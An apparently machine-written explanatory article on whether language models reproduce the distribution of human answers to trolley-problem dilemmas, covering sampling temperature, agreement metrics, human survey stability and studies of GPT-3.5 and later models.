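# Do language models reproduce the spread of human trolley judgments?

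## What is being compared, and how is a match measured?

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in which someone can save several people from death only by an act that kills one other person. Psychologists call such cases sacrificial dilemmas. Philosophers wrote them to test moral principles, and psychologists later put them to large numbers of people, who did not all give the same answer. More recently, researchers have put the same cases to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher can ask a model one question a thousand times and report the percentages of answers for and against acting, as in a survey. Matching the human percentages can mean several things, and a model can do perfectly in one sense and badly in another.

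### The switch, the loop and the footbridge

The literature usually starts from Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot imagines the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track where five men are working onto another with one man on it. She compares him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases trade one life for five, yet most people would have the driver steer towards the one man and would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man. The doctrine of double effect explains the difference by holding that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to aim at it. Foot preferred the explanation that the duty not to injure people is in general stricter than the duty to help them. The driver must injure somebody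 and should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would injure one person in order to help others.

Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name and most of its standard cases. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) describes the switch case, in which the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley away from five people and onto one. Replacing the driver with a bystander challenges the view that killing one is worse than letting five die. A driver who does nothing kills five, but a bystander who does nothing only lets them die, so on that view the bystander would have to leave the switch alone. Thomson thought that the bystander may throw it, but she later changed her mind, as Lillehammer recounts in a collection of essays by several philosophers, also titled *The Trolley Problem*.

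In the loop case, the side track curves back to rejoin the main one. A diverted trolley would come round and hit the five from the other side, except that the one man on the side track is heavy enough to stop it. His body is necessary to the rescue, because turning the trolley onto an empty side track would save no one. Thomson reported that some people feel more discomfort here than in the plain switch case, but she doubted that an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference.

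In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. Lillehammer traces the case to an example that Thomson called "Fat Man" in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976).

Thomson's evidence about what people think was informal. Everyone she asked about the driver case said that turning the trolley was permissible, and everyone she asked about the footbridge case said that pushing was not. Later surveys report percentages. Thomson also noticed that some of the people who agreed that the driver *may* turn the trolley thought that he *must*, while others did not. The share of respondents who say an act is permissible can therefore differ from the share who say it is required, or who say they would do it. A human figure and a model figure are comparable only if they come from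 the same question about the same case.

### Where a model's shares come from

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Strictly, it assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next token. If a prompt describes the switch case and ends by asking for A or B, the model assigns some probability to "A" and some to "B". In the simplest setting, these two probabilities are its response distribution.

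The probabilities start out as raw scores, called logits, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for a setting called temperature,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature widens the differences between scores, making the most probable token more probable, while a higher temperature narrows them. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin with a vocabulary of four words, the most probable word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1. This rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, and falls to 0.27 at temperature 10, where the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so produces the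 same output given the same model and text.

A moral survey run at temperature zero cannot show any spread, whatever the model's probabilities are. A model with a 51% probability of pulling the lever will pull it every time. A high temperature may not produce much spread either if the model strongly favors one answer. With only two possible answers, temperature raises the odds between them to the power $1/T$. Odds of 4 to 1 (an 80/20 split) become 16 to 1 at temperature 0.5, which is 94%, and 2 to 1 at temperature 2, which is 67%. But a model with a 99.9% probability of pulling still pulls in about 97% of runs at temperature 2, and getting down to 80% would take a temperature of about 5. That would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens more probable, and the output may well stop being an answer.

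When the answer is a single letter and the provider reveals the probabilities, a researcher can read the distribution directly. Otherwise the method is repeated sampling: ask the same question many times and count. Sampling is also the natural method for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, as Jurafsky and Martin note that modern models now do by default. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is then a sum over all the chains $r$ that the model might have written:

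$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

By the end of its reasoning, a model may be almost certain to write "A", but that certainty applies only to that chain of reasoning. Another run might reach "B", and the only way to find out is to run the model more times.

### Base models and the training that follows

A model acquires its probabilities in stages. In pretraining, which produces a base model, a developer has the model predict the next word across billions of words of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts it after every miss. The penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If some passage continued with "pull" 80% of the time and with "refuse" the rest of the time, the model would keep its average penalty lowest by giving "pull" a probability of exactly 0.8. Pretraining thus rewards matching the distribution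 of text, not that of a population. Jurafsky and Martin point out that people from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the training data, and those who write about trolleys online are hardly a random sample even of those countries.

Base models are also hard to survey because they may not answer the question. When an early GPT model was told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another instruction, to explain gravity to a six-year-old, because one request can plausibly follow another. Researchers get around this by formatting the prompt so that an answer is the most likely continuation, for instance by ending it with "A:".

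Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, divides it into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Instruction tuning continues the next-word training on examples of requests paired with good responses. The checkable tasks are mostly problems like those in mathematics, where a program can reward a correct answer without a person having to judge it.

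Most of the argument about moral answers concerns preference tuning. In this stage, raters, who may be people or other language models, rank two or more responses to the same prompt. In the classic procedure, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes, developers use thousands of these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a rater would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods raise the probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones. Neither objective requires the 80/20 split that would have minimized the pretraining penalty, so researchers suspect this stage when a model's answers are narrow, though experiments are needed to test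 that suspicion.

### Measures of a match

For a dilemma with two options, $p$ is the share of people who choose to act, and $q$ is the share of a model's runs that give that answer.

Majority agreement is how often the model gives the answer that most people give. If most people act, it equals $q$; if most do not, it equals $1 - q$. For a set of dilemmas one takes the average. (A researcher might instead boil the runs down to the model's most frequent answer and score only that, in which case a model that acts in 51% of runs gets the same full marks as one that acts in all of them.)

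Distributional agreement is how close the model's shares are to the human shares. A standard yardstick is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The distance runs from 0, for identical shares, to 1, for shares with no overlap. With two options it is $|p - q|$. The longer formula matters when a model sometimes declines to answer. If people split 80/20, and a model refuses in half its runs and splits 80/20 in the other half, the model's shares over three options are 40%, 10% and 50%, and the distance is 0.50. Dropping the refusals before calculating the shares would give a distance of 0.

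Distances also have to be calculated for each dilemma before they are averaged. For example, 80% of people might act in one dilemma and 20% in another. A model that always acts in the first and never in the second would match their pooled rate of 50%, even though its distance from them is 0.20 in each dilemma.

Binary entropy measures how divided a set of answers is, without regard to which side is ahead:

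$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Entropy is 0 bits when every answer is the same and 1 bit when the split is even. A model's answers are more divided than people's if $H(q)$ is higher than $H(p)$, and less divided if it is lower.

Another measure is the chance that a randomly drawn person and a randomly drawn run give the same answer, which is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. This is perhaps what people have in mind when they ask whether a model "agrees with us".

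Now suppose that 80% of people would pull the lever. The table shows how five imaginary models would score.

| Model pulls in | Majority agreement | Distance from people | Entropy (people: 0.72 bits) | Chance of agreeing with a random person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of runs | 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 80% |
| 80% of runs | 80% | 0 | 0.72 | 68% |
| 60% of runs | 60% | 0.20 | 0.97 | 56% |
| 20% of runs | 20% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 32% |
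| 0% of runs | 0% | 0.80 | 0 | 20% |

The model that always pulls has collapsed, meaning it gives one answer where people divide. Yet it agrees with a random person 80% of the time, while a model that reproduces the human split exactly agrees only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two randomly chosen people also agree 68% of the time, so the collapsed model agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. When $p$ is 0.8, the chance of agreement is $0.2 + 0.6q$, which rises until $q$ reaches 1. Scoring or training a model on agreement with individual human answers therefore rewards it for always siding with the majority, and a model can have high agreement even if its distribution of answers matches the human one poorly.

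Neither distance nor entropy is enough to measure a match on its own. The models that pull the lever in 100% and in 60% of runs are equally far from people, and only entropy shows that the first is too uniform and the second too divided. The model that pulls it in 20% of runs has exactly the same entropy as people, but most of its runs go the other way.

All of these are also estimates. If a model's true share is 80%, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of four percentage points, so the measured distance will usually be a few hundredths even when the match is perfect. With 1,000 samples, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points.

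### Runs, prompts and models

So far "the model's spread" has meant variation across runs of a single prompt. Researchers also use the phrase for variation across differently worded prompts and across different models, and one kind of variation can be large even when another is absent.

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave survey questions from psychology to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model better known as GPT-3.5. They made about 1,000 separate calls per study at temperature 1.0, treating each call as a participant. On several questions, nearly every run gave the same answer. When asked about its politics, the model identified as conservative in 99.6% of runs, but when the experimenters reversed the order of the answer options, it identified as liberal in 99.3%. The answers barely vary within either prompt, yet pooling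 the two prompts in equal parts would give a nearly even split. A careless reader could take that split for a politically balanced population, when it actually results from the order of the answer options.

Pooling answers across models can produce the same illusion. If eight of ten models always pull the lever and two never do, their combined share is 80% and the distance from the imaginary public above is zero, even though none of the models varies its answer.

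Which of these to compare with the human figure is less obvious than the usual practice suggests. A human distribution is a spread across people, most of whom answer once. Claims about "the model's distribution" normally treat each run as a separate respondent, which makes repeated sampling the counterpart. But all the runs come from one set of trained weights, so they could equally be seen as one respondent answering the same question repeatedly. On that view, a steady answer is no more surprising in a model than in a person with settled opinions, and a thousand runs should be compared with one person asked a thousand times. How well this defends a model's steady answers depends partly on how steady people's own answers are.

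## How widely do people differ on trolley problems, and how stable are their answers?

Survey researchers nearly always find more approval for the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case. The percentages vary a good deal between surveys, so how far a model's answers are from people's depends on which survey is used. A single survey also can't show whether people hold firm, opposed views or whether many would answer differently a week later.

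### Two large surveys

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put trolley cases to visitors to a website between September 2003 and January 2004. About 5,000 people from 120 countries took part, though most came from English-speaking ones. In the switch case, Denise is a passenger on an out-of-control train and can turn it from five people towards one. 89% said it was morally permissible for her to do so. In the footbridge case, Frank can shove a heavy man in front of the train, and 11% called that permissible. The researchers counted only each person's first answer, because answering one dilemma can affect the answer to the next.

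Frank uses the man's body to stop the train, but he also differs from Denise in touching the man and in creating a new threat rather than redirecting an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote another pair of cases in which both agents throw a switch. In one, hitting a man is the means of saving the five, as in Thomson's loop case, and 56% called the act permissible. In the other, the harm to the man is only a side effect, and 72% called it permissible. The difference is 16 points, compared with 78 between Denise and Frank, so the distinction between means and side effects probably explains only part of the larger gap.

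*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected far more answers, from about 70,000 people, through a section of the Moral Machine website, which is better known for its self-driving car dilemmas. Visitors saw the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order, each with two pictures side by side and the question "What should the man in blue do?" Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case.

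| Survey | Question | Switch | One man's body saves five, agent throws a switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Is it morally permissible? | 89% | 56% | 11% |
| Awad and colleagues | What should he do? | 81% | 72% | 51% |

The two surveys differ by 8 percentage points on the switch case and by 40 on the footbridge case. A model that never chooses to push the man would have a distance of 0.11 from one set of respondents and 0.51 from the other, so it could look like a close match or a poor one depending on which survey is used.

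Differences between the samples are more likely to explain the gap than the difference between "permissible" and "should". Anyone who thinks that a man should push presumably also thinks that he may, so the question about permissibility should have gotten the higher share, but it got the lower one. Of the roughly 20,000 Moral Machine visitors who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues also cite work by Hannikainen and colleagues, who found that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. But the surveys also differ in their pictures, in how many dilemmas came before the answer, and in who finds such a website. The two surveys alone are not enough to determine how much each difference contributes to the 40-point gap.

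### Countries

The order of the three cases is much more consistent across countries than the percentages are. In all 42 countries, Awad and colleagues found most support for the sacrifice in the switch case, less in the loop case and least in the footbridge case. The gap between switch and loop was also about the same size in countries with many respondents. The gap between loop and footbridge varied more among countries with large samples than among those with small ones. Sampling error would produce the opposite pattern, and they take this as a sign that culture strongly influences judgments of the footbridge case.

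*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), an earlier project that repeated a large set of well-known psychology experiments in many laboratories, found nearly the same order in trolley data from 19 countries. Awad and colleagues count 17 countries where support was higher for switch than for loop, though the difference was statistically significant in only 11, and 16 where support was significantly higher for loop than for footbridge. The gap between switch and footbridge was smaller than in the original 2007 study. Park and colleagues, who used the same experiments to test GPT-3.5, list it as a Cohen's d of 1.35, compared with 2.50 in 2007. On the usual conversion, 1.35 means that the odds of approval were about 12 times higher for switch than for footbridge. The 2007 approval rates of 89% and 11% give a ratio of about 65.

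People's willingness to sacrifice one person to save others varies by country. Ahlenius and Tännsjö surveyed random samples of 1,000 people in each of the United States, Russia and China, and Chinese respondents endorsed the sacrifice least in all three trolley cases. Awad and colleagues found the same difference between China and the United States, but they warn against reading it as a contrast between East and West. Americans are among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice, while Chinese and Japanese respondents are among the least willing in Asia, and respondents in other Asian countries differ considerably from them.

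Part of this variation is associated with relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across countries, relational mobility's correlation with support for the sacrifice was 0.67 in the switch case and 0.64 in the footbridge case. Other experimenters have found that people trust someone less if he endorses the sacrifice, and Awad and colleagues suggest that people may be more reluctant to endorse it where lost friends are hard to replace. If so, some of the difference between countries may be in what people are willing to say, although Awad and colleagues think social pressure could also change what people believe. The correlations are between country averages from a self-selected sample, so they are weak evidence about why any individual answers as he does.

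Bago and colleagues (2022) tested whether the psychological explanation of the footbridge case also holds across cultures. They focused mainly on personal force, meaning that the agent uses his own muscles on the victim, as when he pushes a man off the footbridge. People in Eastern, Southern and Western countries all judged a sacrifice less acceptable when it took personal force. The researchers could not establish whether personal force has a larger effect in the Eastern and Southern groups when the victim is used as a means, because the result depended on which participants they excluded. They also found no strong link between an individualist or collectivist outlook and people's judgments.

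### Wording and response format

Bago and colleagues asked people for a rating from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), and one of their studies had 7,744 respondents before exclusions. An average rating of 5 could come from undecided people or from two groups at opposite ends of the scale. Converting the ratings into a share of people who would act requires an arbitrary cut-off, so even a study this large provides no percentage to compare with a model's A-or-B answers.

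The question format can change how people rank two acts, as well as how much they appear to support them. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with a total of 719 participants, who judged pairs of actions in sacrificial dilemmas by methods that ought to be equivalent. The method could change which act people judged more moral. A researcher who asks people for ratings and a model for a choice may therefore find a mismatch that would also have appeared between two groups of people questioned in those two ways.

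Most experiments on wording give each version to a different group. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that this design cannot show how much the wording affects individuals. If approval is 10 points higher with one wording, that wording may have moved 10% of people toward approval and no one away from it, or 30% toward approval and 20% away. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to give the same people both versions.

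### Asking the same people again

People's answers can also change when the wording stays fixed. Helzer and colleagues (2017) asked people to answer yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas, then asked some of them again at least eight days later. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66. Averaging hides some inconsistency, because someone who switches from yes to no on one dilemma and from no to yes on another keeps the same average. We can therefore infer little from the correlation about how often people repeat their answer to any one dilemma.

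Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked at six dilemmas one by one. In each, an agent could cause one person's death so that five others would live. The 288 participants, nearly all of them British, rated whether he should do it on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. They answered again six to eight days later, after the researchers had changed the characters' names so that participants would be less likely to recognize the stories.

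About half of all ratings (49%) changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other. The average crossing covered more than three and a half points, while someone who is nearly undecided can cross by moving two, so many of these changes were substantial. The crossings were spread across many people. 54% of participants changed sides on at least one of the six dilemmas, and most of those did so on only one or two.

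Answers to the footbridge case were steadier than answers to most of the other dilemmas. The correlation between sessions was 0.72, and 10% of ratings crossed the midpoint, compared with 20% in the least stable dilemma and 8% in the most stable. A further 12% moved onto or off the midpoint. The six dilemmas did not include the switch case, which is the one people most often put to models.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited these people back for a third session and concluded that they mostly had not changed their minds for a reason. Only 16% of those who returned said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them. Measures of open-minded and reflective thinking did little to predict who changed. A reasoned change of mind ought to last, but the odds of revising an answer between the second and third sessions were about five times higher if the person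 had already revised it between the first and second.

The evidence on persistence is weaker than it sounds. Between the second and third sessions, only 12% of answers crossed the midpoint. Even with five times higher odds of crossing, most people who had changed sides would have stayed there for at least another week. That is compatible with a mixture of real changes and noise, and the study's data can't show how much of each there was.

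### How much of the spread lies between people?

Retest figures make it possible to divide a percentage like 80% into disagreement between people and inconsistency within them. Suppose that each person $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of choosing the sacrifice whenever someone asks, and let $p$ be the average of these probabilities across the population. The variance of one answer from a randomly chosen person is $p(1-p)$, and

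$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ is the variance between persons, which is large if some people nearly always act and others nearly never do. The term $\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$ is the average variance within a person, which is large if individuals' answers are unpredictable. The identity holds because the first term equals $\mathbb{E}[p_i^2] - p^2$ and the second equals $p - \mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$, so they sum to $p - p^2$.

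If someone answers twice, the chance of getting the same answer both times is $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$, or $1 - 2p_i(1-p_i)$. Writing $R$ for the average of this over the whole population, the within-person variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)] = \frac{1-R}{2}$$

Now take a switch case in which 80% pull the lever, so that the total variance is 0.16.

| Answers repeated on retest | Variance within persons | Variance between persons |
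|---|---|---|
| 100% (everyone always repeats) | 0 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 68% (everyone pulls with probability 0.8) | 0.16 | 0 |

Surveying each person once would give a figure of 80% in all three cases. If everyone gives the same answer when asked again, there are four people who always pull the lever for each one who never does. If 68% of answers are repeated, everyone has the same 80% chance of pulling it, so the split comes entirely from chance and doesn't reflect any lasting disagreement.

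The middle row is the closest of the three to what Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, using the 10% reversal rate from the footbridge case. About two-thirds of the variance would then lie between people. This may overstate human consistency, since it counts the 12% who moved onto or off the midpoint as having repeated their answers. If they had been forced to choose a side and had picked one at random in place of the midpoint, about half of them would also have changed their answers, lowering the repeat rate to 84%. The within-person variance would then be 0.08, half of the total, even before counting anyone who chose the midpoint both times.

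The calculation also assumes that people answer independently each time. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make them look steadier than they are. Someone who permanently changes their mind after arguing with a friend adds to the within-person variance, even though their answers aren't random.

How much people stably differ at a given repeat rate also depends on the dilemma. If people divide evenly, as they nearly did on the footbridge dilemma in the Moral Machine data, chance alone would give 50% repetition, not 68%. With a repeat rate of 90%, differences between people would then account for 0.20 of the total variance of 0.25, or four-fifths.

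A repeat rate also doesn't show who is inconsistent. For example, two hypothetical populations could both pull the lever 80% of the time and repeat 90% of their answers. In one, 70% of people always pull, 10% never do, and the 20% with no settled view toss a coin. In the other, everyone has a view but occasionally departs from it, with about 84% of people pulling on 95% of occasions and the rest on 5%.

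This matters if a model is treated as one respondent questioned a thousand times. A model that always pulls would then be an ordinary member of the first population. A model that pulls 80% of the time would match the public as a whole but no individual, because nobody in either population pulls at that rate. If the model instead stands in for the whole public, the one that pulls 80% of the time is the better match, and the one that always pulls misses most or all of the real disagreement between people.

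### Longer series of answers

Two sessions are too few to distinguish people who answer at random from people who occasionally slip. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the same pairs in up to ten sessions. In the second of their two small studies, stability was about 86% to 88% on controversial pairs and 99% on uncontroversial ones.

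Their "stability" is the share of occasions on which a person gave their more frequent answer, so it can't fall below 50% and isn't comparable to the repeat rate used above. If everyone had a stability of 87%, two answers from the same person would agree only about 77% of the time. If the instability were concentrated in a few people who answered at random, the agreement rate could be as high as about 87%. Either way, people contradicted themselves on hard pairs at least as often as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants changed sides on the footbridge.

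*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version. It analyzed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, each with 60 choices between two patients. Each choice listed eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past drinking and past violent crimes. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and less consistent when some facts favored one patient and some the other.

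The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session to see which facts they were weighing. Some people came to rely on fewer facts over the sessions, so they had changed how they decided. Other people's choices fluctuated with no such pattern, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. Whether a developer should treat these two kinds of change alike depends on what a language model ought to match.

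Kidney choices are an imperfect guide to trolley cases, because the respondent saves one person either way and kills nobody. But Keswani and colleagues found that people were less stable on pairs close to their own tipping point, and there is no obvious reason why this should apply only to kidneys. If it also holds for trolley problems, each person's answers to dilemmas that many find hard will vary more than a single retest figure for "trolley problems" suggests. These need not be the dilemmas that divide the public most, since people can disagree even when each is certain of their answer.

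### What the choice to sacrifice expresses

Psychologists often call the choice to sacrifice one person to save five "utilitarian". Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences, counting everyone's welfare equally, and it favors saving the five in the standard cases. Kahane and colleagues argued in 2015 that these answers do not reflect an impartial concern for the greater good. Utilitarianism also requires large personal sacrifices for distant strangers, and someone can choose to push the man off the bridge without accepting that requirement. They may think only that five deaths are worse than one, or they may be less bothered than others by harming someone.

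Conway and colleagues replied in 2018 that such answers do reflect concern for the greater good, but that the usual way of scoring them hides it. A single answer reflects both concern for outcomes and aversion to doing harm, so someone may accept the sacrifice because he cares a lot about outcomes or because he has very little aversion to doing harm. They separated the two using process dissociation, which compares answers to dilemmas where harming someone does more good than damage with answers to dilemmas where it does more damage than good.

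Let $U$ be the probability that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer, and $D$ the probability that aversion to harm decides it when outcomes do not. If the harm would do more good than damage, the person refuses with probability $(1-U)D$. If it would do more damage than good, both tendencies lead to refusal, so the person refuses with probability $U + (1-U)D$. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives $U$.

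Two people who each refuse 20% of the beneficial sacrifices would look identical on the trolley cases alone, even if they refuse harmful sacrifices at very different rates. If one refuses 95% of the harmful ones, then $U = 0.75$ and $D = 0.8$, so she cares a great deal about outcomes and also dislikes doing harm. If the other refuses only 40%, then $U = 0.2$ and $D = 0.25$, so he cares rather little about either.

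The reply therefore defends a link between sacrificial choices and moral concern across a set of contrasting dilemmas, but it does not show that a single answer to the switch case is a good test of anyone's moral theory. Hauser and colleagues had already found that most of their respondents could not give a justification that explained both of their judgments. If 80% of people pull the lever, it does not follow that 80% are utilitarians, and the same caution applies to a model that pulls it in 80% of runs.

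## Do models give the human shares of answers on the classic dilemmas?

Mostly they don't, and giving nearly the same answer every time is only one of the ways they differ from people. GPT-3.5 almost never approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, but on the switch case it was more divided than people are, and most of its answers went against the human majority. Several later models choose the sacrifice more often than people do, while one small model came within about 12 percentage points of the human shares on average. Researchers' methods range from running one prompt a thousand times to asking a single question in a chat window, and not all of them can measure a share.

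### GPT-3.5 on the switch and the footbridge

Park and colleagues' comparison is still one of the cleanest, although the model they tested, GPT-3.5, is now several generations old. They ran it 1,030 times on a single survey that included both trolley cases, and told it to answer each question with one capital letter. The survey came from *Many Labs 2*, whose 6,842 participants had also said whether each act was morally permissible.

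| Case | People who call the act permissible | GPT-3.5 runs that do | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 71% | 36% | 0.35 |
| Footbridge | 17% | 0% | 0.17 |

GPT-3.5's answers collapsed only on the footbridge case. On the switch case they had an entropy of 0.94 bits, slightly more than the 0.87 bits for people, but 64% of runs rejected an act that most people accept. The model's answers were twice as far from people's on the switch case as on the footbridge case, so a check for uniform answers alone would miss the larger discrepancy.

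Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs diminish diversity of thought?*, a blog post about the study, misreports the 36% figure. It describes GPT-3.5 as utilitarian 36% of the time "on one run", but a single run gives only one answer to each case, so it can't produce a percentage. The figure is the share of all 373 runs in which GPT-3.5 approved of diverting the trolley.

Park and colleagues coined the term "correct answer" effect for when a question that divides people gets the same answer in at least 99% of a model's runs, as if it had one correct answer. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. The effect prevented them from analysing six of their 14 replications as planned, including the trolley study, because their chosen statistics require some variation in the answers. For example, an odds ratio divides the odds of approval in one case by the odds in the other, and the model's odds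 of approving the footbridge push were zero. They therefore could not measure how much its answers differed between the two cases, although it approved of the switch more often than the push, as people do.

The effect also appeared on questions that weren't moral. In all 520 runs, the model chose a kiss from a favorite movie star over $50, while people in *Many Labs 2* split 51 to 49. When asked whether a supermarket could use footage of the respondent in a commercial, the model agreed in 99.7% of runs, compared with 54% of people.

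Park and colleagues reversed the answer options on the nine questions with uniform answers to test whether the order of the options had caused the uniformity. On six of them, including the footbridge question, at least 90% of runs still gave the original answer. In the footbridge case, 1,023 of 1,030 runs still called the push impermissible. On one of the other three, a choice between a 1% chance of the kiss and a 1% chance of the money, the share preferring the kiss dropped from 100% to 54%.

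They did not reverse the options on the switch case, because its answers already varied. The 36% is therefore less reliable than the zero, since a model this sensitive to order might have approved of the switch much more or much less often with the options reversed.

Two reviewers suggested another explanation, that the prompts didn't specify who was answering, whereas survey participants are all different. Park and colleagues therefore reran the footbridge question and told the model to respond as a person with a randomly chosen gender, age, religion, ethnicity and education. All 982 responses still called the push impermissible.

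### Smaller spread and exaggerated effects

Total collapse is the extreme case. More often, a model's answers vary, but less than people's do. In another of Park and colleagues' replications, this inflated the measured effect. Some participants rated the generosity of a person who gives an expensive scarf, and others rated a person who gives a cheap coat that still costs more than the scarf. People rated the scarf-giver higher, at 5.50 on average compared with 4.61. GPT-3.5's averages were 5.97 and 3.99, so the gap roughly doubled. But Cohen's d, the standard measure of the effect, rose from 0.78 to 9.25. This was mostly because Cohen's d divides the gap by the standard deviation of the answers, and GPT-3.5's answers hardly varied within each group.

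Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, asked whether this narrowness was limited to the GPT-3 family. They repeated eight published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 Chat 70B, and compared the standard deviation of the answers in each condition. GPT-4's answers were closest to people's overall, but the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less. The models came from four companies, so OpenAI's methods are unlikely to fully explain the narrowness.

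Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from the default of 1 to 1.2 to give it a fair chance to vary, because its answers had varied very little in preliminary tests. An increase that small does little to change how often a model gives an answer it strongly favors. They also chose a temperature for each model after a few trial runs, and found that the settings did not seem interchangeable between models. The amount of variation in each model's answers therefore depends partly on the experimenters' choices. The study is evidence that these models vary less than people, but it is weaker evidence of how much less.

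### Repeated questions to later models

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, used the trolley problem to test whether judges could safely use language models as advisers. They gave three OpenAI models 41 vignettes based on the trolley problem or similar dilemmas. GPT-3.5 answered each vignette 100 times, GPT-4 answered 25, 50 or 100 times, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, answered 25 times. Repeating the vignettes made it possible to measure the share of each answer as well as the most common one. Overall, the models chose the sacrifice substantially more often than people who answered the same vignettes.

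Park and colleagues found the reverse, with their GPT-3.5 approving of the sacrifice less often than people did in both cases. The two results need not conflict. The name GPT-3.5 covers more than one model, and a tendency across 41 vignettes can have exceptions. Park and colleagues also asked whether the act was permissible, while Engel and colleagues asked how the model would decide. Their GPT-3.5 often refused to decide, so its shares depend on how one counts refusals.

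Twenty-five repeats are rather few for telling a small minority from none. If a model's true rate of choosing to push in the footbridge case were 11%, the human figure that Hauser and colleagues reported, it would still refuse 25 times in a row about 5% of the time ($0.89^{25}$), and an experimenter would wrongly record a collapse to a single answer. With 100 repeats, the chance of this is less than one in 100,000.

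The age of the human answers might matter too. The vignettes come from work that Mikhail, Hauser and colleagues published between 2002 and 2011. If the human answers are equally old, and acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen since then, the models' answers would be somewhat closer to those people would give today.

The journal version of the study adds four models from other companies. According to its abstract, quoted in Roth's (2026) blog post *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human respondents, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong bias toward the sacrifice. Sonnet 4.6 is much more recent than GPT-4, so evidently not all newer models share the OpenAI models' strong preference for the sacrifice.

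A model that always gives the same answer could rank closest to the human shares without reproducing their spread. On the switch case, a model that always pulled the lever would have a distance of 0.11 from the 2007 survey, while Park and colleagues' GPT-3.5, which did vary its answers, had a distance of 0.53.

A model that comes close to the human shares of answers on one set of vignettes may not do so on another. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) compared 22 models with a human survey on moral dilemmas, systematically varying the consequences, emotional content and relationships. The changes shifted judgments toward breaking the moral rule at stake in nearly all the models, but the changes with the largest effect on models were different from those with the largest effect on people.

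### Personas in place of repeated runs

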